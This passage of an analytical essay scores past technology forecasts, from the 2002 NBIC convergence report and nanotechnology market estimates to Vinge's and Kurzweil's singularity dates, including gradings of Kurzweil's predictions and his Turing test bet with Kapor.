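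Only one of the ten came true on time. These are among the report's boldest claims, so counting all of its claims would probably give a higher success rate. The one that came true was also easy to predict, because the United States had fired missiles from Predator drones over Afghanistan shortly before the workshop met in December 2001.

Brain interfaces have made real progress in medicine. In 2023 two teams in California used them to turn attempted speech into text for women who could no longer speak intelligibly. The systems reached 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. But few people have such implants. Elon Musk's Neuralink had implanted its device in 12 people by September 2025, and its rival Synchron in ten. More than a million people have had a cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve, but that technology was already on sale in the 1980s. All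 these devices are for people who have lost an ability or never had it. The 2002 report envisaged healthy people using brain interfaces for work and sport, but no company offers one for that purpose.

Brain-to-brain communication is much further off. In an experiment published in 2019, two people watched a falling block in a game like Tetris, and a computer read from their brainwaves whether they wanted to turn it. Magnetic pulses passed their answers to a third person, who saw a flash for "yes" and then decided whether to turn the block. Five groups of three decided correctly about 81% of the time. Each message carried only a single yes or no, and took longer to send than a simple gesture would have.

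The closest thing to a replacement organ in 2026 comes from a gene-edited pig. Tim Andrews, a New Hampshire man, lived with a kidney from one for 271 days in 2025 before doctors removed it, and formal trials have begun. An American company also won approval in December 2024 for blood vessels grown from human cells, for patients with serious injuries. But blood vessels are simpler than kidneys or hearts, and nobody has grown a working human version of either organ for transplant.

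No government launched a Human Cognome Project under that name. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, ended without the simulation of a human brain that its founder had promised. The wiring diagram of a fly's brain, finished in 2024, covers about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram would not by itself explain how a mind works.

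Progress towards a predictive science of society is even harder to find. In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, 160 research teams received thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 American families and tried to predict six outcomes, including school grades and evictions. The best models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. Forecasting one household differs from forecasting a riot, but the result gives little reason to expect that more data will be enough to make society predictable.

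### What the contributors expected

For the 2005 volume, Bainbridge collected 76 applications that the convergence reports had mentioned most often, including the 20 from "Future Prospects" and six very general ones. He asked 26 contributors to the reports when each might be achieved and how beneficial it would be, on a scale from 0 to 10. He used the median date because a few people answered "never", which can't be averaged. The medians ranged from 2010 to 2085, with machines equivalent to a human brain coming last. The contributors rated adequate food, clean air and clean water the most beneficial (9.2) and weapons controlled by thought the least (4.5).

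Bainbridge wanted only a convenient measure of how far there was to go and did not expect accurate predictions. The answers still undermine the editors' claim about 20 years. Nine of the 20 "Future Prospects" had median predicted dates of 2025 or later, including 2030 for brain interfaces and 2050 for the exploitation of space. The 26 respondents had all written for or spoken to the convergence programme, so they were hardly sceptics, but they became more cautious when they considered each item separately.

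By December 2026, the median dates for 41 of the 76 applications had passed. Sixteen of these forecasts are too vague to score, including the one that convergence would "greatly unify science and education" by 2025. The table covers the other 25.

| Median date | Application | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Virtual battlefields transform military training | On time | Armies were using them widely by then. |
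| 2010 | Soldiers have much better information and connections | On time | American units in Iraq could see each other's positions on a screen. |
| 2015 | People anywhere get information instantly, in a form that suits them | Late | Chatbots now tailor the answers. |
| 2015 | Wearable sensors tell everyone about their health, pollutants and hazards | In another form | Watches track the heart; phones show readings from public air monitors. |
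| 2015 | Smart clothing measures pollution, humidity and ultraviolet light | In another form | People look these up on a phone. |
| 2015 | Disabled people can use the internet as quickly as others | Not happened | In 2025 automated tests found faults on about 95% of a million popular home pages. |
| 2015 | Changes to their biochemistry give soldiers more endurance | Not happened | Stimulants were already in use in 2005. |
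| 2020 | Teams cooperate across language, culture and distance | In another form | Video calls and translated captions remove part of the difficulty. |
| 2020 | New weapons and "invulnerable data networks" protect the country | Not happened | Russian hackers entered several American government departments that year. |
| 2020 | Networks of cheap sensors constantly monitor crops and animals | In another form | Farmers rely more on satellites and on sensors in their machines. |
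| 2020 | Scientists import methods from other fields, such as language processing for genetics | Late | AI models of proteins became widely available in 2021. |
| 2020 | Combat aircraft do everything by themselves except fire | In another form | People still control most large armed drones from a distance. |
| 2020 | Personal devices show what food and other things contain | Not happened | Pocket food scanners never caught on. |
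| 2020 | Secure networks configure and protect themselves | Not happened | They can configure themselves, but people still have to defend them. |
| 2020 | Very efficient tools extract new information from DNA and proteins | On time | Sequencing a human genome cost less than $1,000. |
| 2020 | Sound or touch stands in for a missing sense | On time | Phone apps could describe a scene aloud to a blind person. |
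| 2020 | Small, cheap sensors reach places that were inaccessible to security forces | On time | Soldiers had camera drones that fit in a hand. |
| 2020 | Cheap sensors give error-free warning of attacks | Not happened | Detectors still miss threats and raise false alarms. |
| 2020 | Information systems learn from people's behaviour | On time | Social media and online shops depended on this. |
| 2025 | Robots and software agents are far more useful | On time | Software agents are; household robots lag behind. |
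| 2025 | The body is more durable and resists ageing | Not happened | American life expectancy rose by about a year and a half from 2005 to 2024. |
| 2025 | Treatments compensate for many disabilities and eradicate some | Not happened | No common disability has disappeared. |
| 2025 | Brain monitoring improves students' attention | Not happened | A Chinese school stopped using such headbands in 2019 after a public outcry. |
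| 2025 | A science of services emerges | On time | It has its own journals and courses. |
| 2025 | Many people carry an AI adviser that understands their emotions | On time | People ask chatbots on their phones for personal advice. |

Nine of the 25 forecasts (36%) came true on time. Two more came true late and five in another form, for a total of 64%. A few of the hits are scored generously. For example, services science exists as a subject, but the forecast was also that it would make service businesses more successful. People at IBM who were promoting the subject wrote one of the book's chapters.

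A median date is roughly a forecast that a development is as likely as not to have happened by then. If the contributors were well calibrated, about 12 or 13 of the 25 should have come true on time. But if the claims were independent, there would still be about an 11% chance of nine or fewer doing so, so the evidence that the contributors were too optimistic is weak.

Four of the predicted applications required someone to improve the human body or control attention through the brain, and all four failed. Another four depended on cheap sensors for chemicals or other hazards, and none arrived on time. Nearly all the correct predictions involved collecting and processing information, which became cheaper every year.

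A European survey of the same period had a similar outcome. Nanowerk's *Survey results* (2006) reports that the research network Nano2Life asked 139 experts from 30 countries about 20 possible developments over the next 25 years in nanobiotechnology, the use of nanotechnology in biology. The experts expected nanoscale tools to work inside cells by 2013 and nanomachines to work inside the body by 2021. *The Future of Nanobiotech Predicted*, a summary by the reader Quadraginta on the technology site Slashdot, adds sensors that could detect a single molecule by 2015 and artificial organs by 2020, though another account gives 2018 for organs grown outside the body.

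The sensors arrived when predicted. In 2015 the British company Oxford Nanopore put on general sale a pocket-sized device that reads single strands of DNA as they pass through a tiny hole. The tools inside cells took a different form from the one predicted. CRISPR, first used to edit human genes in 2013, cuts DNA with an enzyme that biologists took from bacteria instead of engineering from scratch. The predicted organs and nanomachines have not arrived. The experts were right more broadly that practical uses would come mainly in medicine and were doubtful elsewhere.

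### The trillion-dollar market

In 2000 a National Science Foundation workshop report also estimated that the world market for nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. Lab Manager's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available*, which reproduces an announcement from the Foundation, reports that the market reached that size two years early. The consultancy Lux Research put revenue from "nano-enabled products" at $339 billion in 2010 and more than $1 trillion in 2013.

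Those totals include the full price of each product. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* cites an example from Cientifica, another consultancy, in which a drug costs $100 a dose and contains ten cents' worth of nanomaterial. The analysts count the full $100, a thousand times the value of the material. In one of Lux's examples, every Chevrolet Impala would count because one of its components contains nanoparticles.

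Narrower definitions give far smaller totals. BCC Research's *Nanotechnology* (2010), which counted mainly nanomaterials and the tools for working with them, forecast nearly $27 billion for 2015. The firm's *Global Nanotechnology Market Will Grow by over $100 Billion* (2023) gives a total for 2022. For the United States alone, Kiley's *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (2023) summarises a study that the federal nanotechnology programme commissioned.

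| What the count includes | Place | Year | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole products that need nanotechnology to compete | World | 2013 | $1 to $1.2 trillion |
| Whole products that need nanotechnology to compete | World | 2020 | $3 trillion |
| Whole products that need nanotechnology to compete | United States | 2020 | $750 billion |
| Selected nanotechnology companies, plus the chip industry | United States | 2022 | $268 to $297 billion |
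| Selected nanotechnology companies | United States | 2022 | $67 to $83 billion |
| Nanotechnology, narrowly defined | World | 2022 | $57 billion |

The narrow world total for 2022 is smaller than the total for selected American companies that year, so even the low estimates disagree. At the high end, Roco's American figure for 2020 is more than two and a half times Kiley's widest figure for 2022.

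The forecast was "on time" under its own definition, which counts products for which nanotechnology is a key to competitiveness, but about 37 times too high under BCC Research's. The wider definition has some merit. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* argues that sales of the materials are only one measure of their importance, and a ten-cent ingredient can indeed make a $100 drug possible. A useful estimate would compare that drug with the best one available without the ingredient, but neither method does this.

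The success is also weak evidence that a new industry had appeared. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) cites an earlier Lux estimate that nanotechnology brought in $158 billion in 2004. Established materials and processes accounted for 92% of that, including microchips with features under 100 nanometres, which chipmakers would have produced even without the nanotechnology label. The council's reviewers could not verify the basis of the estimates. Official statistics never settled the matter either. In June 2015, the year the forecast was for, the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2015) reported that data on revenue and market share were "not available".

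Low research spending is another sign that most of the revenue had little to do with nanotechnology. Companies spent about $10 billion on nanotechnology research in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, while Lux put product revenue that year at $731 billion. Research spending was therefore about 1.4% of revenue, whereas chipmakers commonly spend more than 10%. Roco's estimate of six million nanotechnology workers in 2020 does not independently support the revenue figures, since it comes from dividing revenue by $500,000 per worker.

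Other forecasts made in the same way did worse. Lux had expected about $1.5 trillion in 2010, more than four times its own later count. The American Ceramic Society's *Nanotech market to reach $3.1 trillion by 2015* reports that Lux expected $1.08 trillion in American sales alone by 2015, which the country had still not reached five years later, even by Roco's count. The market research firms' forecasts were too high. The government's forecast, the most cautious of the trillion-dollar ones, is the only one that can be called a success.

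### Did the big successes come from convergence?

Some of the most important advances since 2002 look like good evidence for the thesis. mRNA vaccines protected huge numbers of people against Covid-19, CRISPR lets doctors correct genetic diseases, and AI models predict the shapes of proteins. Each drew on more than one science, though they fit the thesis to different degrees.

The vaccines fit it best. Injected RNA breaks down quickly, so the makers enclose it in fatty particles roughly 100 nanometres wide that carry it into cells. Biochemists had discovered how to alter the RNA so that it provoked less inflammation. Structural biologists had learned to hold the spike proteins of related viruses in the right shape, and Moderna could start work from a genome sequence that Chinese scientists posted online in January 2020. Roco can fairly count this as nanotechnology, because the vaccines would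 not work without the particles. But chemists had developed the particles over decades from liposomes, artificial fatty bubbles first described in the 1960s. Specialists from separate fields combined their results without needing a unified science.

Gene editing came mostly from molecular biology. Microbiologists were studying how bacteria defend themselves against viruses, and in 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed how to direct that defence at a chosen stretch of DNA. In the trial behind the first approved treatment, for sickle-cell disease, 29 of 31 patients had no severe attack of pain for at least a year. Other fields played a smaller part. Computers helped to find the bacterial sequences, and nanoparticles have since become one way to deliver the editing tools.

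Google DeepMind trained its protein model, AlphaFold, on about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century, and used a technique from language processing in its design. The 2005 survey had predicted almost exactly this kind of borrowing between fields by 2020, which may be the programme's best forecast.

None of the three advances needed all four fields. Cognitive science is missing from the first two and contributed only indirectly to the third, through psychologists who helped develop neural networks in the 1980s. Most modern research has the computer in common, not the control over matter at the nanoscale that the editors had expected. Roco has since added AI to the original four as a separate foundational field.

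Almost any modern product uses several sciences, so a supporter can always credit convergence. Bainbridge and Roco set a stricter standard in 2005 by excluding the ordinary growth of interdisciplinary work. By that standard, gene editing and AlphaFold do not count, and the vaccines are at best a partial success.

### Nordmann's doubts and Roco's reviews

The European expert group had 25 members and finished its report in July 2004. Nordmann defined converging technologies as ones that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". On this view, fields converge only when someone chooses a problem, such as obesity or the processing of human language, and brings together whatever kinds of knowledge might help, including social science. They do not converge just because they work at the same scale.

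The group doubted that engineers could improve the mind by working on its physical parts. Meaning, emotion and social life may depend more on how people grow up together than on anything an engineer can adjust. Nordmann compared the plans for cognitive enhancement to fitting an artificial leg without understanding how people walk. He recommended improving people's tools and surroundings, which he called "engineering for the mind", over engineering of the mind.

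He illustrated the point with a short story. In it, companies sell a brain implant that gives its owner access to a wealth of information. The implant never works for 5% of buyers, another 5% lose access within three months, and some of the rest have to close their eyes and concentrate to use it. A few suffer brain damage. A wristband that people can talk to has already been offering the same services for years, and the implant fails.

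Nobody has yet sold such an implant, so half of the story remains untested. The other half was accurate, because people now get information by talking to a phone or watch, without surgery. Neuralink's first patient had a milder version of the trouble with access. Within weeks of his operation in January 2024, some electrode threads slipped out of place, and engineers had to change the software to restore his control of the cursor.

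Nordmann's group also imagined people with simple depression talking to a "highly sophisticated 'talking head'" that would listen for as long as they wanted. In a trial published in 2025, 106 adults with mental health problems had access to a chatbot called Therabot, and symptoms fell by about half on average among those with depression. The group also imagined a chip that would take thousands of health measurements anywhere. Theranos, an American company that promised hundreds of tests from a drop of blood, collapsed in 2018 after its technology was found not to work.

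The Europeans were too confident that the kind of convergence they wanted would not exist unless someone deliberately set its goals. They suggested tackling obesity as one goal, but the treatment that finally made a large difference, a class of drugs that imitate a gut hormone, came from decades of hormone research and competition between drug companies. The Europeans also assumed, as ISTAG did, that everyone would one day live among ambient computers and smart materials.

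CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes the European debate as more diverse than the American one, in which academics and others outside government had largely been marginalised. This matters for the later reviews because Roco's 2023 review, though it contains valuable data, assesses his own work. He proposed the American nanotechnology programme at the White House in 1999, chaired the committee that ran it, and co-edited the report that contained the trillion-dollar forecast.

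Roco's forecasts of product types show the risk. In 2006 or earlier, he told the National Research Council that there would be four generations of nanotechnology products. Simple coatings and materials had appeared in 2001, and active devices such as transistors and targeted drugs in about 2005. Three-dimensional nanosystems would follow around 2010, and systems of molecules, each with its own structure and role, around 2015. The 2023 review contains the same sequence with almost the same dates, but uses it to describe the topics of scientific papers. Chemists publish a great deal about molecular machines, and three won the Nobel Prize in 2016 for their work on them. But the fourth generation of products has not arrived, since molecular machines of this kind are still laboratory devices.

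## How have Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates for the singularity fared?

It is too early to say whether Vinge and Kurzweil were right, because Vinge's range ends in 2030 and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. AI systems now do so much intellectual work that the dates around 2030 look far more plausible than when the two men chose them. But several steps Kurzweil expected along the way are late or have not happened, including cheap computers as powerful as a brain and a detailed understanding of how the brain works.

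### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge listed four ways technology could create minds greater than human ones. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might work so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge expected the software to take longer, after many false starts.

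Vinge's headline forecast, "within thirty years", was wrong. The thirty years ended in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. GPT-4 could pass many professional exams, but it was not more intelligent than people overall, and no singularity followed. Vinge's more careful range, 2005 to 2030, has four years left.

Vinge's forecast is hard to score if people working with computers count as a route to superhuman intelligence. In 1993 he thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. If such a pair counts as superhuman, the forecast had come true before he made it. Only the first route, a machine that is more intelligent than people by itself, gives a fair test.

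Vinge also wrote that, if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of such complicated chips. Processor clock speeds did stop rising in about 2005, but the cause was heat, and chipmakers kept increasing total performance by putting several processors on each chip. That same year, *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005) presented the singularity as one of several possible futures for hardware. Vinge still favoured it, but he had allowed for the possibility of being wrong more than most people who quote his dates do.

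### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil gave many more dates, and they shifted a little from one text to the next. In the table, the dates he gave in 1999 come from The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a combined review of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and interview with him. The 2001 dates come from his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), and the 2005 dates from *The Singularity Is Near* and its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). The last column uses his Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008).

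| Milestone | 1999 | 2001 | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's processing power | – | 2010 | 2010 | – |
| A $1,000 computer does so | 2020 to 2025 | 2020 or 2023 | 2020 or 2023 | 2020 |
| Scientists can scan or model the whole brain | 2020 to 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2020s | 2020s |
| AI reaches human level | 2029 | – | End of the 2020s | 2029 |
| $1,000 of computing matches all human brains together | – | 2049 or 2050 | 2049 | 2055 |
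| The singularity | – | – | 2045 | – |

Kurzweil has used at least two definitions of human-level AI. In 2005 he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. The other definition is much wider, and a machine could pass the Turing test without coming near to meeting it. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has often given 2029 as the date for a machine that can "do everything that any human being can do". In his 2008 article he included emotions, musical talent and physical movement in the definition.

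### How a price curve becomes a date

Kurzweil derived his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that progress speeds up because people use each generation of technology to build the next. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but he expected a new method to take over each time. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines. From 1910 until 1950 this speed took three years to double. Over the next 16 years a doubling took two years, and by 2001 it took only about one.

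Kurzweil put this into equations in the appendix to the 2005 book. Let *V* be the computing speed that a given sum buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge (*V* = *c*₁*W*) and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed (d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*). Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which means exponential growth. He then added that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise exponentially, and called the result double exponential growth.

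The second assumption is the weak point because it has no term for problems becoming harder as engineers solve the easy ones. If difficulty rose in proportion to existing knowledge, so that d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*/*W*, knowledge would grow in a straight line, even with the rest of the first model unchanged. Kurzweil's evidence for his version was the historical curve, so the argument depends on that curve continuing.

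He fitted this formula to the twentieth-century machines, where *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

*S* = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 2023 this gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. By 2005 he was using 10¹⁶. So $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing in about 2023.

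Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware alone would not think, and he expected the software to come from studying the brain. He predicted that the resolution of brain scans would double every year, letting scientists understand every region of the brain within two decades and write working models of those regions by the mid-2020s. He expected a machine to be able to pass the Turing test a few years later.

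Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on a further calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructed from his book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend about $10¹² a year on computers. That spending would add 10²⁶ calculations per second of capacity each year, equal to ten billion human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which Kurzweil considered enough for a singularity. In his own appendix, however, $1,000 doesn't buy that much until 2049, four years after his date for the singularity. AI Impacts also pointed out that he never measured software progress in years, so his argument doesn't show that software would keep pace with hardware.

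### What $1,000 buys now

The supercomputer date was nearly right. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second in November 2011, less than a year late.

The $1,000 computer is much further behind. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games and AI, went on sale in late 2022 for $1,600, or about $900 in 2000 dollars. It performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit calculations per second, 120 times fewer than Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. He had assumed the simpler calculations that neural networks need, so the card's 6.6 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second may be a fairer comparison. That is still 15 times too few, and the price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

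The gap has been widening. The next card in the series, the RTX 5090, came out in January 2025 at $2,000 and offered almost the same number of calculations per dollar as its predecessor. By Kurzweil's formula, the number should have risen more than fivefold in that time. Growth over a longer period was faster, but still well below his curve. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, found that calculations per dollar on graphics processors doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. By Kurzweil's formula, they should have been doubling every 11 months by 2023. At the slower rate, about $1,000 in 2000 dollars would buy 10¹⁶ of the simpler calculations in around 2034.

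This also undermines one of Kurzweil's defences. He argued that an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain would move the date by only a few years. His appendix gives a second estimate, 10¹⁹, for a simulation that includes the details of every connection. That thousandfold increase delays the $1,000 brain by about nine years on his formula, but by 25 years with a doubling every two and a half years.

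### From 86% to 7%

Kurzweil's supporters often point to his record on predictions for nearer dates. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, a figure that journalists have often repeated, as in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*.

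Stuart Armstrong, who also led the 2014 study of famous AI predictions, was dissatisfied with the existing gradings and recruited volunteers for his own. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the same predictions into 172 statements. Nine volunteers graded as many as they liked on a five-point scale, from true to false with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering website, graded more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019, using the same scale. He asked the graders to ignore the effects of the pandemic and to judge whether each statement was true, regardless of how hard it had been to predict.

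In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu checked a different sample, Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. An admirer of Kurzweil had cited the list in an article to support the 86% figure, so Luu used the version from when the article appeared.

| Grader | Sample | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% entirely or essentially | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
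| Armstrong's second group | Statements from the same set | 30% true or weakly true | 57% false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true | 65% false or weakly false |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | – |

In the 2019 exercise, half the marks were "false" outright. The longer horizon made Kurzweil less accurate, although in his theory exponential trends make the distant future easier to foresee than most people think.

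*More on technological forecasting accuracy*, by another futurist, found Kurzweil's marks for his own predictions "essentially sound". It also reported a similar exercise in which the futurist graded his own forecasts, rating 66% correct and 22% essentially correct. The total of 88% is close to the 86% Kurzweil gave himself.

### Why the graders disagree

The difference in the number of predictions explains little of the gap. Even if Armstrong's 25 extra statements had all been false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still have been 74% of 172. Most of the gap comes from how the graders read particular sentences.

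Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this as true because people carried phones in their pockets, clipped music players to their sleeves and wore hearing aids that contained chips. But a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the clothing, and a stricter grader would say that people got some of the benefit in another form.

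A second dispute concerns the translating telephone, which would translate an English speaker's words into Japanese for a friend on the other end. Kurzweil admitted that no such product was on sale in June 2009, but he treated the phone apps that appeared later that year, including one for English and Spanish, as a success. He also argued that his predictions were for decades rather than single years, so something a few years late was still "essentially correct". But a working app for one pair of languages falls short of a telephone that people can rely on, and a few years' delay is a large error in a ten-year forecast.

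Marcott recounts in *Prediction* that Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he meant that people would no longer see or carry computers, he was wrong. If he meant only that they would use small devices instead of desktop machines, the forecast was still not a success, because that had already happened. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* pointed out that people in the room probably had BlackBerrys and Treos in their pockets when he spoke.

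Outside graders have weaknesses too. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked a statement about smart motorways false and the next one, that local roads would still be mostly ordinary, true. The two counted equally, though the second needed no foresight. A commenter suggested that volunteers might also have missed existing technologies that were not well known. In the 2019 exercise, the volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false.

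Even so, Kurzweil's 86% is not a credible measure of what an ordinary reader in 1999 would have learned about 2009. A figure between 30% and 42% is more believable, and it is respectable for forecasts this specific. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

### Which types of prediction did well

The table applies the usual five verdicts to 17 of the more definite predictions. Many are included because people have argued about them, so the overall success rate is not a fair estimate of Kurzweil's record. The differences between types of prediction are more informative.

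| Prediction | Due | Verdict at that date | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | | |
| A supercomputer matches the brain | 2010 | Not happened | Late |
| Three-dimensional chips are common | 2009 | Not happened | Late |
| Carbon nanotubes are a prevalent form of circuit | 2019 | Not happened | Not happened |
| Spinning disks have vanished from computers | 2019 | Not happened | Not happened |
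| A $1,000 computer matches the brain | 2023 | Not happened | Not happened |
| **Software ability** | | | |
| A computer beats the world chess champion | 1998 | On time | On time |
| Phones translate conversations | 2009 | Not happened | Late |
| Computers read documents and understand them | 2010s | Not happened | Late |
| Neural networks and genetic algorithms use most computing power | 2019 | Not happened | Late |
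| **Daily use** | | | |
| Clothes and jewellery commonly contain computers | 2009 | Not happened | In another form |
| Most portable computers have no keyboard | 2009 | Not happened | Late |
| Glasses or contact lenses provide full virtual reality | 2009 | Not happened | Not happened |
| Most teaching and meetings take place at a distance | 2019 | Not happened | Not happened |
| **Health and society** | | | |
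| Most wars are between states and small armed groups | 2009 | On time | On time |
| Smart roads carry long-distance traffic | 2009 | Not happened | Not happened |
| Computer security is the US Defense Department's main focus | 2009 | Not happened | Not happened |
| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | 2011 | Not happened | Not happened |

All four software predictions have now come true, although only the one about chess came true on time, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Counting the last of the four as true is generous, since neural networks do nearly all of that work and genetic algorithms do very little. Two of the five hardware predictions came true, along with two of the four about daily use and one of the four about health and society. A reader commenting on Armstrong's results in about 2020 noticed the same pattern across the whole set, with Kurzweil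 overestimating changes in hardware and biology but doing much better on software.

This is odd, because his method starts with hardware. He was right that computing would become much cheaper, but he often also predicted which component would make it cheaper, and engineers found it easier to keep improving silicon.

Kurzweil's prediction about life expectancy failed because the trend he started from was wrong. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that the annual gain would exceed a year within ten years. Luu pointed out that the actual gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with no sign of acceleration. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which does not lengthen the longest lives.

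The two predictions about teaching and meetings briefly came true in 2020, when the pandemic forced people to use video calls. Such calls had made both possible for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person.

### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the stake is $20,000. The money will go to the winner's chosen charity, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and a lifetime of experience, and that a machine without them would reveal that it wasn't human.

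Alan Turing left many details of his 1950 test open, so the two men wrote their own rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). In each trial, three judges interview one computer and three people by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours of conversation in all. The people try to seem human, and everyone may lie about their past. The computer then has to pass two tests:

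- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

Even a perfect imitation of a person could easily fail the second condition in a single trial. If the judges could only rank the candidates at random, the computer would have a nine in 16 chance, or about 56%, of meeting it. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member might have to settle that.

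Researchers have run much easier versions of the test. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, persuaded a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human after five-minute chats. Kurzweil tried the chatbot, was unimpressed, and did not claim the money. He expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real success.

The best evidence so far comes from an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had instructions to act as a shy young person who knew internet slang, but only 36% of the time without those instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23%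 of the time.

GPT-4.5 passed Turing's test in that form, and models have improved a lot since. But the bet gives each judge 24 times as long with the machine. In two hours a judge can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate a new game, or check whether an invented childhood stays consistent. The computer also has to hide its strengths, because no ordinary person answers hard questions in six languages within seconds. A company that wants a useful assistant has little reason to train it to do this, so Kurzweil could lose the bet even after AI has overtaken people in most intellectual work.

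Forecasters still think Kurzweil will probably win the bet. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 forecasters together put the chance at 85% on a question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). Traders on Manifold's prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put it at 60%. That market pays out for Kurzweil only if the foundation declares him the winner, so part of the difference may reflect the risk that nobody organises the test properly in time.

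### How close AI is to Kurzweil's 2029

In his most recent book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and the singularity to come by 2045.

On the narrower definition, he has a good chance of being right. The best systems of December 2026 write software, prove new mathematical results and hold long conversations at a level that few people can match in all three. He seems less likely to be right on the wider definition, which requires an AI that can do everything any person can do. Such an AI would have to repair an old house's plumbing, nurse a confused patient and cook in a stranger's kitchen, and no robot on sale can do such work reliably. It would also have to learn a new job from months of experience, as an employee does, whereas current models mostly depend on notes and on retraining by their makers. Three years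 is a short time to solve all of this, though AI researchers have recently solved several problems that looked just as distant.

Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but consistently too early. Adding ten years would move his 2029 date to 2039, and doubling the time from 1999 would move it to 2059. Neither correction fits the software predictions well, because the translating telephone came a decade or so late but the ability to read came only a few years late.

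### Would a correct date vindicate the method?

If AI reaches human level in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, that would be weak evidence for his law of accelerating returns. Many futurists have named a year for human-level AI, and if their guesses are spread over a century, somebody will be close whatever methods they used. The intermediate steps Kurzweil predicted are a better test, because he gave a date and a reason for each.

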